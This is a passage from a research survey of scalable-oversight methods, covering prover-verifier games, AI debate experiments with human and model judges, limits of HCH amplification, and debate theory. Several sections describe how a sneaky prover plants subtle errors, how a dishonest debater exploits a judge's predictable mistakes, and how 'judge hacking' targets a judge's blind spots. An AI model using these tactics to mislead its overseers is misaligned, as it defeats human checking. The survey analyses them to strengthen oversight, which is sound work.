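Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of the later errors. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to add an opposing debater, because a single error in an otherwise sound solution is hard to find in 45 seconds, but a debater who knows where it is can point to it.

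#### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60 per cent instead of 80.

Kim and Lee try to avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, which it did in 99.8 per cent of test cases. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. In their own, much weaker version of the earlier method, a single model that had to be both correct and checkable was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. They suspect this was partly because the model could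 not reason before writing its proof.

The translations became shorter and better structured as training went on. But Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so nobody knows yet whether people can check them as easily as the solutions from the earlier method.

### Whole debates

In most debate experiments, the judge reads everything both sides wrote and picks one of two answers, which is different from confirming a final statement. She can pick the right answer without checking any particular step, either by guessing or because one debater sounds better informed. She can also pick the wrong one after losing track of a long exchange, even though she would have noticed the false step if shown it separately. Unlike a judge in Ideal Debate, she has to choose an answer even if she isn't sure.

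So the results are only indirect evidence about whether a judge can verify the last step. They do show whether arguments from both sides bring ordinary people closer to the truth.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Researchers typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. If the judge does better with two debaters, the opponent probably helped.

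Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Four studies set the pattern:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges with limited time one or two rounds of argument. The judges did not become more accurate.
- Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from human judges. Debate worked better than consultancy, where many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.
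- Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text and used language models as debaters. Debate helped both human and model judges, and it helped more after the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive.
- Kenton and colleagues (2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

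Hiding the text from the judge makes a large difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. A debater who supplies a verified quotation lets the judge settle a hard question by reading a sentence. That is a good way for a debate to end, but it is little evidence of the judge's ability to tell whether a conclusion follows.

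### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate also works for people who already have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant first judged whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. They could ask questions throughout and judged the claim again at the end.

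Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Most of the difference between the two methods came from the mainstream group, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent with consultancy. The sceptics improved with both methods. They ended up 4.7 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

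The consultancy sessions show how hard it is to judge an argument when nobody argues back. Consultants arguing for the truth changed the minds of 75 per cent of the judges who were wrong at first (83 sessions), but consultants arguing for the falsehood also changed the minds of 51 per cent of those who were right at first (140 sessions).

Having an opponent made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

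Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50 per cent confidence every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and much worse after consultancy.

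The study is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than its design suggests. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0 per cent of the claims correctly and the mainstream group 64.2 per cent, so a person's general view of the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether she would be right about a specific claim, such as one about masks.

### Ten technical topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, linked general and specific beliefs more closely. They cite a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann which concludes, according to its title, that prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems more than the argument's quality does. In their own experiments, Carro, Mester and colleagues used 507 human judgements to test whether debate can overcome such beliefs.

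The experiment used ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each topic came with a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone may believe that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. She then has to choose between two statements about the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. Her general belief makes the false statement seem more plausible.

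About half the participants held the false general belief. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of at most 100 words each.

In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3 per cent) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. After correction for multiple tests, a change this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.028).

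Consultancy did not make people more accurate. Of 80 people, 41 were right before it and 39 after, since 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than the rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

#### How strong is the result?

The debate group improved partly because it started so low. A group guessing at random would get at least 53 out of 92 right about one time in eleven. The difference between the debate and consultancy groups' final scores is also small enough to be chance.

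Carro and colleagues have more data on the same question from two other experiments, in which people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Together, the three experiments had 324 judges, of whom 157 were right before the debate and 190 after it. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. The combined data are much better evidence that debate helps, but they show a smaller effect, with accuracy rising from 48 to 59 per cent.

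Accuracy improved most among people who started with the false general belief. In the main experiment, it rose from 20 to 44 per cent for them and from 62 to 70 per cent for the others. So more than half of those with the false belief still chose the wrong statement after a debate in which one side had argued for the truth.

The remaining 89 debate judges read about one statement and then answered a question about another from the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the first question. This could mean they had changed their general beliefs, but it is also compatible with no effect.

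#### Voting and confidence

The largest gains came from combining judges. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of the groups before reading the debate and 62.5 per cent after. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

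Much of this is what we would expect from averaging. If three people are each right 59 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 63 per cent of the time. When votes were weighted by confidence, the final result was right for two more of the 72 groups, which is too few to say much about the value of weighting. Voting also can't correct an error that most members share. In groups where most people held the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44 per cent of the time after the debate.

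Discussion did not improve accuracy further. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards, though average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

| Experiment | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
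| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues: vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to keep. Carro and colleagues found that 75 per cent of answers with a stated confidence of at least 85 were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all answers in that sample. Fewer than three in ten answers met that threshold. The people who gave them were surer than the judge who, in Harth's view, has failed to verify a statement, yet a quarter of their answers were wrong.

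#### What the judges could not check

In one debate on supersonic aircraft, the first debater says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the second says that nobody had developed an aircraft that could fly reliably at supersonic speed. A quick web search could settle this, but Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet, books or chatbots, so they had to decide which debater sounded more believable.

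This rule was necessary because otherwise people could have looked up the answer without reading the debate. It also meant that many of the judges could not verify the claim their debate depended on. The accuracy of 59 per cent measures how well people judge when a debate ends on a fact they can't check. They would probably do much better if they could look up that one fact, as the judge could in the dispute about the software library.

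The questions also differ from the ones that debate is supposed to help with, because their difficulty comes from the specialist knowledge they require rather than from a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts check them.

### When the judge is a model

Researchers often replace the human judge with a language model, which is cheaper and can judge thousands of debates. But results with model judges don't predict results with human judges well, or vice versa.

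Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the larger models had little to gain, since they probably knew the relevant facts from their training. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges were after a debate.

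To create judges who started out wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. It is hard to tell what these results show about changing a judge's mind, because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first part of that instruction.

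Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges when they gave the models personas that matched the human participants. These models judged 78.5 per cent of the claims correctly after debate. Models without personas judged 69.8 per cent correctly, about the same as the human judges.

Elasky and colleagues studied a task in which the judge can, in principle, check everything. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, argues that the solution is correct or incorrect. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, unlike the debaters in most earlier studies.

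They tried five combinations of strong debaters and weaker judges. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of them and made no clear difference in the other two. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones.

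In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, when the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, the judge worked through that input. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as though it were testimony. The judge also checked the solution less often than it did without a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions held or failed together, so the study can't show which matters more.

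When Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's first response, the judges did just as well. On these tasks, one specific objection that the judge could test helped about as much as the whole debate.

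## Is the human's step harder in amplification than in debate?

A debate judge checks a breakdown of the question that a debater has proposed, while a person in HCH must find her own sub-questions and combine the answers. Harth compares the first debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to demonstrate a result, and the person in HCH to a student who still has to find it.

For some questions this makes little difference. Someone who needs 987 × 123 will probably split the multiplication much as a debater who knows the product would. For Euclid's theorem it matters a lot. The proof is short once you decide to look for a prime missing from a given finite list, but many people who had never seen the proof wouldn't think to do that.

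### A decomposition oracle

Harth thinks it is almost fair to describe Ideal Debate as HCH plus a "decomposition oracle", an imaginary device that gives each person in the tree the best way to split her question. She would then only have to see what the answers to the parts imply, so debate could work even if HCH doesn't.

He shows how this could happen with a toy case. A correct answer has *n* possible explanations, each with one premise and one implication statement. In one explanation, both statements have difficulty 1. Every other statement has difficulty 10¹⁰⁰. The person in HCH has time to look at a hundred explanations picked at random, and she can derive the answer if she finds one whose difficulties add up to at most 100.

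If *n* is a million, her chance of seeing the good explanation is 1 in 10,000. The first debater in Ideal Debate can search all million explanations and present the good one, so the judge only has to verify a statement of difficulty 1. Real people don't search at random, so this example shows only that an easy explanation can exist without HCH finding it.

### How fast does the human's task grow?

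Harth suggests judging whether HCH can solve hard problems by looking at one person's task, which is to solve a problem with the help of an oracle that can solve slightly easier ones. Let *h*(*x*) be the difficulty of this task when the problem itself has difficulty *x*. Harth asks how fast *h*(*x*) grows as *x* increases.

Suppose she can manage any task up to difficulty 10. If *h*(*x*) = *x*/2, HCH works for problems up to difficulty 20 and then fails. If *h*(*x*) = log₂ *x*, it works up to 1,024. If *h*(*x*) never rises above 8, it works for every problem, because each level of the tree can rely on the level below. (These functions are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real one.)

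This question parallels his question about how the difficulty of the final statement grows in debate. The two answers could differ even for the same person, because *h* includes the work of finding sub-questions.

### Asking and solving by turns

Harth expects *h* to keep growing because of what he noticed about his own thinking. He couldn't multiply 12 by 17 in his head in one step, so he first came up with an easier problem, 10 × 17, then found 2 × 17, and then added 170 and 34. Someone choosing a Christmas present might similarly ask herself what her friend's hobbies are or what the friend has complained about lately. He sees ordinary thinking as a form of Factored Cognition, except that we produce one sub-problem at a time and keep changing how we divide the problem as we learn.

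Harth then compares a person who has an hour at the top of an HCH tree with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. The first gets far better answers because a whole tree works on each of her questions, but she can ask only so many in an hour. The second can alternate between asking and solving millions of times. Harth calls the first person's disadvantage the alternating problem.

How serious it is depends on how much one answer helps. If each answer brought her a tenth of the way to the solution, ten would be enough for any problem, however hard. Harth rejects this idea after considering three mathematical problems:

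- To write 1/(*a* + *bi*) in the form *c* + *di*, it helps to ask how to make the denominator a real number. The answer is to multiply by *a* − *bi*, and the exercise is then nearly finished.
- For the exercise about operators on **R**⁷, learning what "nilpotent" means is a small step.
- For the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, known as Goldbach's conjecture, looking up a known result about primes achieves almost nothing.

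He finds it more plausible that the value of an answer depends on how much she already understands. Someone studying a chess position may work through several lines before she notices that one bishop could trap her queen in most of them. She can then ask how to deal with the bishop, a much better question than any she could have asked at the start.

#### The growth model

Suppose each answer increases her progress by a fraction *c* of what she has already achieved. If she starts with progress 1, her progress after *t* questions is

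*f*(*t*) = (1 + *c*)ᵗ.

If *c* is 0.1 and the person in HCH asks one question a minute for an hour, she reaches 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. Harth supposes that the lone thinker, who spends only a few seconds on each question, gets a thousandth as much from it, so her *c* is 0.0001. After a million questions she reaches 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. At five seconds per question, this takes 58 days of continuous thought, but she passes the 300 reached in HCH in less than 80 hours.

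These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the lone thinker gained a hundred-thousandth from each question instead of a thousandth, she would reach only 2.7, far behind the person in HCH. If each answer added a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the progress made so far, the original values would give 7 for the person in HCH and 101 for the lone thinker, so she would still be ahead, but by a factor of 14 rather than about 10⁴¹.

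The scale of progress is also arbitrary. On a logarithmic scale, 300 and 10⁴³ become about 2.5 and 43, so we can't tell from the model how much more the lone thinker could achieve. Harth calls it an approximation and notes that real progress is highly uneven.

His conclusion about HCH needs only the weaker assumption that sixty answers, however good, can't take a person beyond a certain level of understanding. Up to that level, people who get perfect answers from below can give perfect answers themselves. At the first level of difficulty where an hour is too short to build the necessary understanding, someone fails even though every answer she received was right. The people above her then can't rely on her answers.

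#### Asking which question to ask

The person in HCH could get help with this. Her first question could be "What is the best way to think about this problem?", and a tree would work on it. Harth doubts that the tree could answer well, because if good questions come from earlier answers, finding the perfect ones should be about as hard as solving the problem.

He cites his own sequence, where two of the earliest drafts answered sub-questions that turned out to be useless. He says he would not have realised this without writing them. He also points out that people get stuck, which shouldn't happen if a modest effort always produced another useful sub-problem. He speculates that finding the right split may even be most of the work.

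But people also get stuck because they are tired or have fallen into a habit of thought, and a fresh person lower in the tree might notice an approach they had missed. We can't learn by introspection how often that would happen.

### What gets lost in writing

Harth's other obstacle, which he calls the translation problem, is that people in the tree can communicate only in text. If others spend 1,000 hours on a sub-question, the person who asked it receives what they wrote but not the understanding they gained.

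This prevents her from learning skills that take many examples, including most new cognitive primitives. Important results can also get lost. Someone answering a sub-question may ask a further question whose answer matters more to the original problem than her own does. If she doesn't realise this, she leaves that answer out of her reply, and the person at the top never sees it. Harth believes his concept of Ideal Debate began as a footnote in a draft. If someone else had written the draft and sent him only a summary, he might never have seen the idea.

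Text also makes it harder for the human to get help choosing questions later on. By then, she wants to know how best to approach the problem given everything she has found out. She would have to write all of that down, and whoever answers would have to absorb it, although the tasks in Factored Cognition are supposed to be mostly independent.

Christiano's preferred version, strong HCH, relaxes some of these limits by letting a person return to someone she has already consulted and refer others to that person. Harth thinks this would help with missing context but solve little else.

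Debate avoids the alternating problem because the first debater can begin with the best sub-questions. The debater still has to explain itself in text to a judge who can't learn many new skills along the way. Harth says he can't say much about how serious this is when the debater is extremely intelligent.

### Harth's forecasts and what Ought did

Harth tentatively concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent. He gave an 85 per cent probability that Ought would not manage to use a structure like strong HCH to demonstrate something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. The participants would have to be unfamiliar with the material and have at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the sequence, he would have said 50 to 60 per cent.

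He gives debate about an 80 per cent chance of not failing because of a fundamental problem, meaning one that would affect even Ideal Debate. He considers this figure inflated because it includes cases where practical problems stop debate before a fundamental flaw can show. He puts the chance that Ideal Debate itself would work at perhaps 60 per cent, and says nobody can test this. He is optimistic mainly because he hasn't found an argument that debate must fail, though he admits he hasn't found one that it must work either.

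The prediction about Ought seems to have come true. Ought's project page for Factored Cognition lists no such demonstration. The latest experiment with people on the page, about film reviews, is from January 2020, before Harth made his prediction. The two entries from 2022 are tools for writing programs that combine calls to language models. In September 2023, Ought spun off its research assistant Elicit as a separate company, and most of Ought's staff joined it (Ought, 2023).

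This is weak evidence for Harth's view of HCH, because Ought seems to have moved on to other work rather than tried the exercise and failed. In a public question session in August 2022, Ought said its early experiments were hard to interpret. When one failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better.

By then, Ought was dividing up work for language models, and people could plan many of the splits in advance. In one of its examples, the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind is split into whether the participants knew which treatment they got and whether the researchers knew. The first leads to the question of whether there was a placebo, and eventually to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Once someone has thought of this split, it can be used for thousands of papers. But a split planned in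 advance doesn't help with a problem that nobody has seen before, which is the case Harth worries about.

### Could a much larger tree succeed?

Shah broadly agrees with Harth's sequence but isn't convinced that HCH would fall short of superintelligence. He imagines a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) people. With two sub-questions per person, the tree needs 100 levels, so iterated amplification could approximate it in 99 rounds if the model learned perfectly each time. Shah guesses that imperfect learning might multiply the number of rounds by 100, which he still considers feasible. With that many people, or even a billion, he doesn't expect the tree to reason like an individual, and approaches closer to brute force become more practical.

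In Harth's toy case, brute force would work, and nobody would need an insight about where to look. The person at the top could split the million explanations in half and pass each half to someone else, who would split it again. After twenty levels, each person would have at most one explanation to test, and whoever had the good one could pass it back up.

Harth rules this out, as he does perfect chess, because no trained model could do that much work. Shah's argument works best for searches that a model can learn to shorten, for instance by recognising which approaches to a proof are worth trying. We don't know how many hard problems are like this, and HCH as a thought experiment can't settle the question.

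Shah's view also explains why he wouldn't learn much from small experiments. He didn't expect a few people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees early on, such as automating the splits or reusing earlier results. It chose very hard tasks because a success would have supported a case for safety and a failure would not have ruled out Factored Cognition. But if failures with small groups don't count against HCH, its supporters need another test that could count against it.

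### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thought in 2022 that plenty of evidence already existed. In an essay he labelled an uncharitable rant, he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly humans split up intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but bureaucracies still fail because good coordination and clear divisions between tasks are scarce.

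One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract than the two of them would together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he sees no good general solution.

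He also cited a 2018 Ought experiment, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns working on 40 mathematical programming puzzles, and each saw only the notes and code of earlier programmers. They solved four puzzles in 48 hours of work. The longest chain had 41 programmers and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody found in their ten minutes.

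One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending his whole turn reading. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. His difficulty is much like the translation problem, though each participant also inherited many notes that a person in HCH would not normally see.

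The experiment is weaker evidence than four out of 40 suggests. The players together spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans thought a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes, so many puzzles may have received too little time. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice. The players also worked in a chain rather than a tree.

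#### Are copies of one person different?

Shah replied that he had expected the relay to go badly. He had predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would make one of the puzzles more than fifty times slower to solve. He thought HCH could be vastly larger than a real bureaucracy and would have other advantages over one. Its members would all pursue the task, and because they would all be the same model, designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once instead of teaching it to every employee.

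Wentworth accepted the point about designing the cooperation once, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should already be testing it on people. He was not persuaded that greater size would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that people with the same goal still have to find out what each choice would require the others to give up.

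A third commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating which risks were acceptable. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and pay the house according to the risk they took. So shared aims and honesty were not enough, but a good rule helped a lot. The example also partly supports Shah, who expects HCH to be able to develop such rules.

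Splitting works for some problems, as assembly lines show. Wentworth argues that a safety strategy based on splitting has to work for every essential part of the problem, and that one part people can't split could make the strategy fail. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about questions that involve the real world.

He dismissed debate too, comparing it to an extremely long jury trial. But most of his evidence concerns people who have to divide up work and pass on the results, and a debate judge does neither. He also objected that someone deep in the HCH tree might reply with an urgent and persuasive message instead of an answer. If each person above finds it convincing, it can reach the top, and in a very large tree the most persuasive messages would prevail even if everyone meant well. This objection applies less directly to debate because an opponent has a reason to challenge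 such a message, although the judge may still believe it.

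## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

Harth's theorem covers only an honest first debater, and he considers a dishonest one separately. A capable second debater can make a debate about a false answer end on a false statement, so the first debater can win only if the judge accepts that statement as true.

Harth has conflicting intuitions about whether the first debater could do this. The judge should accept only statements she is certain of, and these should all be simple. The debater would then need a false claim that looks simple and obviously true, which sounds extremely hard to find. But the debater may be far more intelligent than any human, and it is easy to imagine the judge losing.

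The altered claim 5 in the proof about operators is false only when *v* is the zero vector, so a judge could miss the error. A judge who always tries extreme cases would catch it, but a capable debater could look for a false claim that passes her usual tests.

Harth also worries that the first debater might only appear to follow the rules while using its text to manipulate the judge. He strongly suspects that running Ideal Debate literally would be disastrous. He thinks the judge should at least be able to stop the debate early and declare a winner, and the second debater should probably be able to report manipulation. He would keep these additions to a minimum because they loosen the structure that his theorem relies on.

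One of his readers thought the game needs a judge who accepts only what is entirely true, and doubted that anyone could be so strict outside mathematics. The reader suggested that both AIs take turns defending an answer, with the shorter argument winning if the judge accepts both. This would help if lies usually take longer to defend than truths, but a lie would still win if the judge accepted both arguments and the lie's was shorter.

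### One error in a hundred

Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 statements, and the judge would get 1 per cent of them wrong. If the debaters choose a path at random, she makes a mistake in one debate out of a hundred.

A judge who is right about 99 per cent of 1,000 statements could still be wrong in almost every debate if the debaters can predict her ten mistakes. If the answer is true, the second debater can steer the debate towards a true statement that she will reject. If the answer is false, the first debater can build its argument so that the falsehood ends up in a claim she will accept.

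An honest first debater can partly defend itself by predicting which true statements the judge would reject, then either explaining them further or choosing another argument. The second debater can do less against a carefully constructed lie. If each explanation contains only one false statement, the second debater has only one way to keep pursuing the falsehood, and the first debater has chosen where it leads.

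Now suppose a scheme needs all 1,000 judgements to be right, like an HCH tree in which any wrong answer spoils the result. If her errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Asking several people and taking the majority would help enormously:

| Judges per statement | Chance that the majority is wrong about a statement | Chance that all 1,000 verdicts are right |
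|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

But voting doesn't help if all the judges get the same ten statements wrong, so it matters a great deal whether their mistakes are random or systematic.

### The human as an oracle

The theory of debate mostly sets this question aside and treats the human as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in one step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the usual model. Someone writes instructions for a long computation that can consult the oracle. The oracle gives the answers the human would give, though it can also stand for search results or sensor readings. The correct answer to the original question is defined as the one this computation would usually reach.

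The human in this model can be inconsistent, but she can't be wrong about the questions she answers, because her answers help define what is correct. The theory is about how two debaters can lead a judge to the result of the whole computation without running all of it.

In a 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, which Holland and colleagues use, the first debater goes through the computation and states, at each step, how likely the next bit is to be 1. The second debater can accept this probability or stop the debate and challenge it. After a challenge, the verifier repeats that one step many times and compares the average with the stated probability. If the step is a question for the human, the verifier has to collect many independent answers to that question from her.

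The number of repetitions depends on *K*, which limits how much the final result can change when the oracle's answers change slightly. With *d* = 150*K*, rounded up, the verifier takes 192*d*² log 100 samples. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million, even with natural logarithms. The formula is there to make the proof work, and asking a person the same question that many times would be impractical. Even doing so would only show, almost exactly, how often she says yes, and not whether yes is the right answer.

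#### Reading only a few bits

Other theoretical work concerns how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest and plays well. In their 2026 result on logical circuits, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

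Their main theorem is about PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, even if it takes exponentially long. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also gets some fixed extra information for each input length. They prove that these are exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits of a debate about an input of length *n*. Doubling the input's length raises this limit by only a constant amount.

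The judge can't do much better than this. If she reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, she can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If every bit of a million-bit input can affect the answer, she must be able to reach all million positions, so she needs to read at least 20 bits.

The proof applies the method from the circuit example to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. This works because the judge in the theorem is a machine whose calculation everyone knows. Alice couldn't do the same for a human judge, who relies partly on cognitive primitives that even she can't inspect.

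Reading fewer bits also doesn't make her more reliable on each one. If she has a 1 per cent chance of misreading any bit, her chance of reading all 23 correctly is 0.99²³, or about 79 per cent. Twenty of the bits tell her which gate to check. If she misreads one of those, she will check a different gate, probably find nothing wrong with it, and let Alice's false result stand. She is more likely to misjudge a claim in an ordinary argument than to misread a bit, but the problem is similar. One mistake can do more damage when the verdict depends on fewer judgements, and the debaters choose which judgements she makes.

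### Errors in unknown places

A judge makes a systematic error when she tends to get the same kind of question wrong. One possible cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, treats it as a challenge for scalable oversight.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving propose a way to limit the damage. They assume that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that we don't know which ones. The distribution describes how often each question comes up.

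In their protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark in advance questions that make up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's argument for a false statement relies on the human's errors, Bob can mark the questions the human gets wrong and correct the answers. Bob can also use his marks to sabotage Alice when she is telling the truth, so she needs an argument that survives this. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

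In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, if each is equally likely to come up and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can mark ten of them. If Alice has eleven arguments that share no judgements, he can spoil only ten. But if all her arguments depend on the same judgement, he can spoil them all with one mark. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to keep out false ones.

#### How many true answers would survive?

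A commenter on the post described a case in which the oracle would be almost no help to Alice. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers about that program are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob could mark every relevant one, and Alice would have to prove her claim without the oracle. Many practical questions may be similar, because the judgements that bear on one medical trial are also a tiny fraction of all the judgements a person could make.

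The commenter also asked how to measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger teams that have more time and expertise. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little. The second method would keep the system useful, but it wouldn't show that ε is high enough to cover the errors people make.

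#### Which questions does the error rate describe?

The choice of μ creates another problem. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions that people normally face from the questions that trained debaters would put to them. Suppose the judge answers 99 per cent of a million ordinary questions correctly. The 10,000 she gets wrong might include 300 strange ones that rarely come up. If the debaters learn to end every debate on one of those 300, she is wrong every time, although her error rate on the million is still 1 per cent.

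Developers can see which questions their trained debaters ask, but they would still need evidence that people answer those questions well. The questions may also change whenever the debaters receive more training.

Bob's list of marked questions would also be far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving would instead save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever a question for the human came up, they would ask Cliff whether to mark it, then reset him so that earlier questions couldn't affect his answers. They would also test him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and they don't yet know how to let him do this during the debate instead.

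### Would a jury help?

"Judge hacking" means exploiting a judge's biases to win a debate. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. In 2026, he published *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Voudouris proposes using more judges, which he expects to help when their errors are fairly unrelated but to make matters worse when they share a bias.

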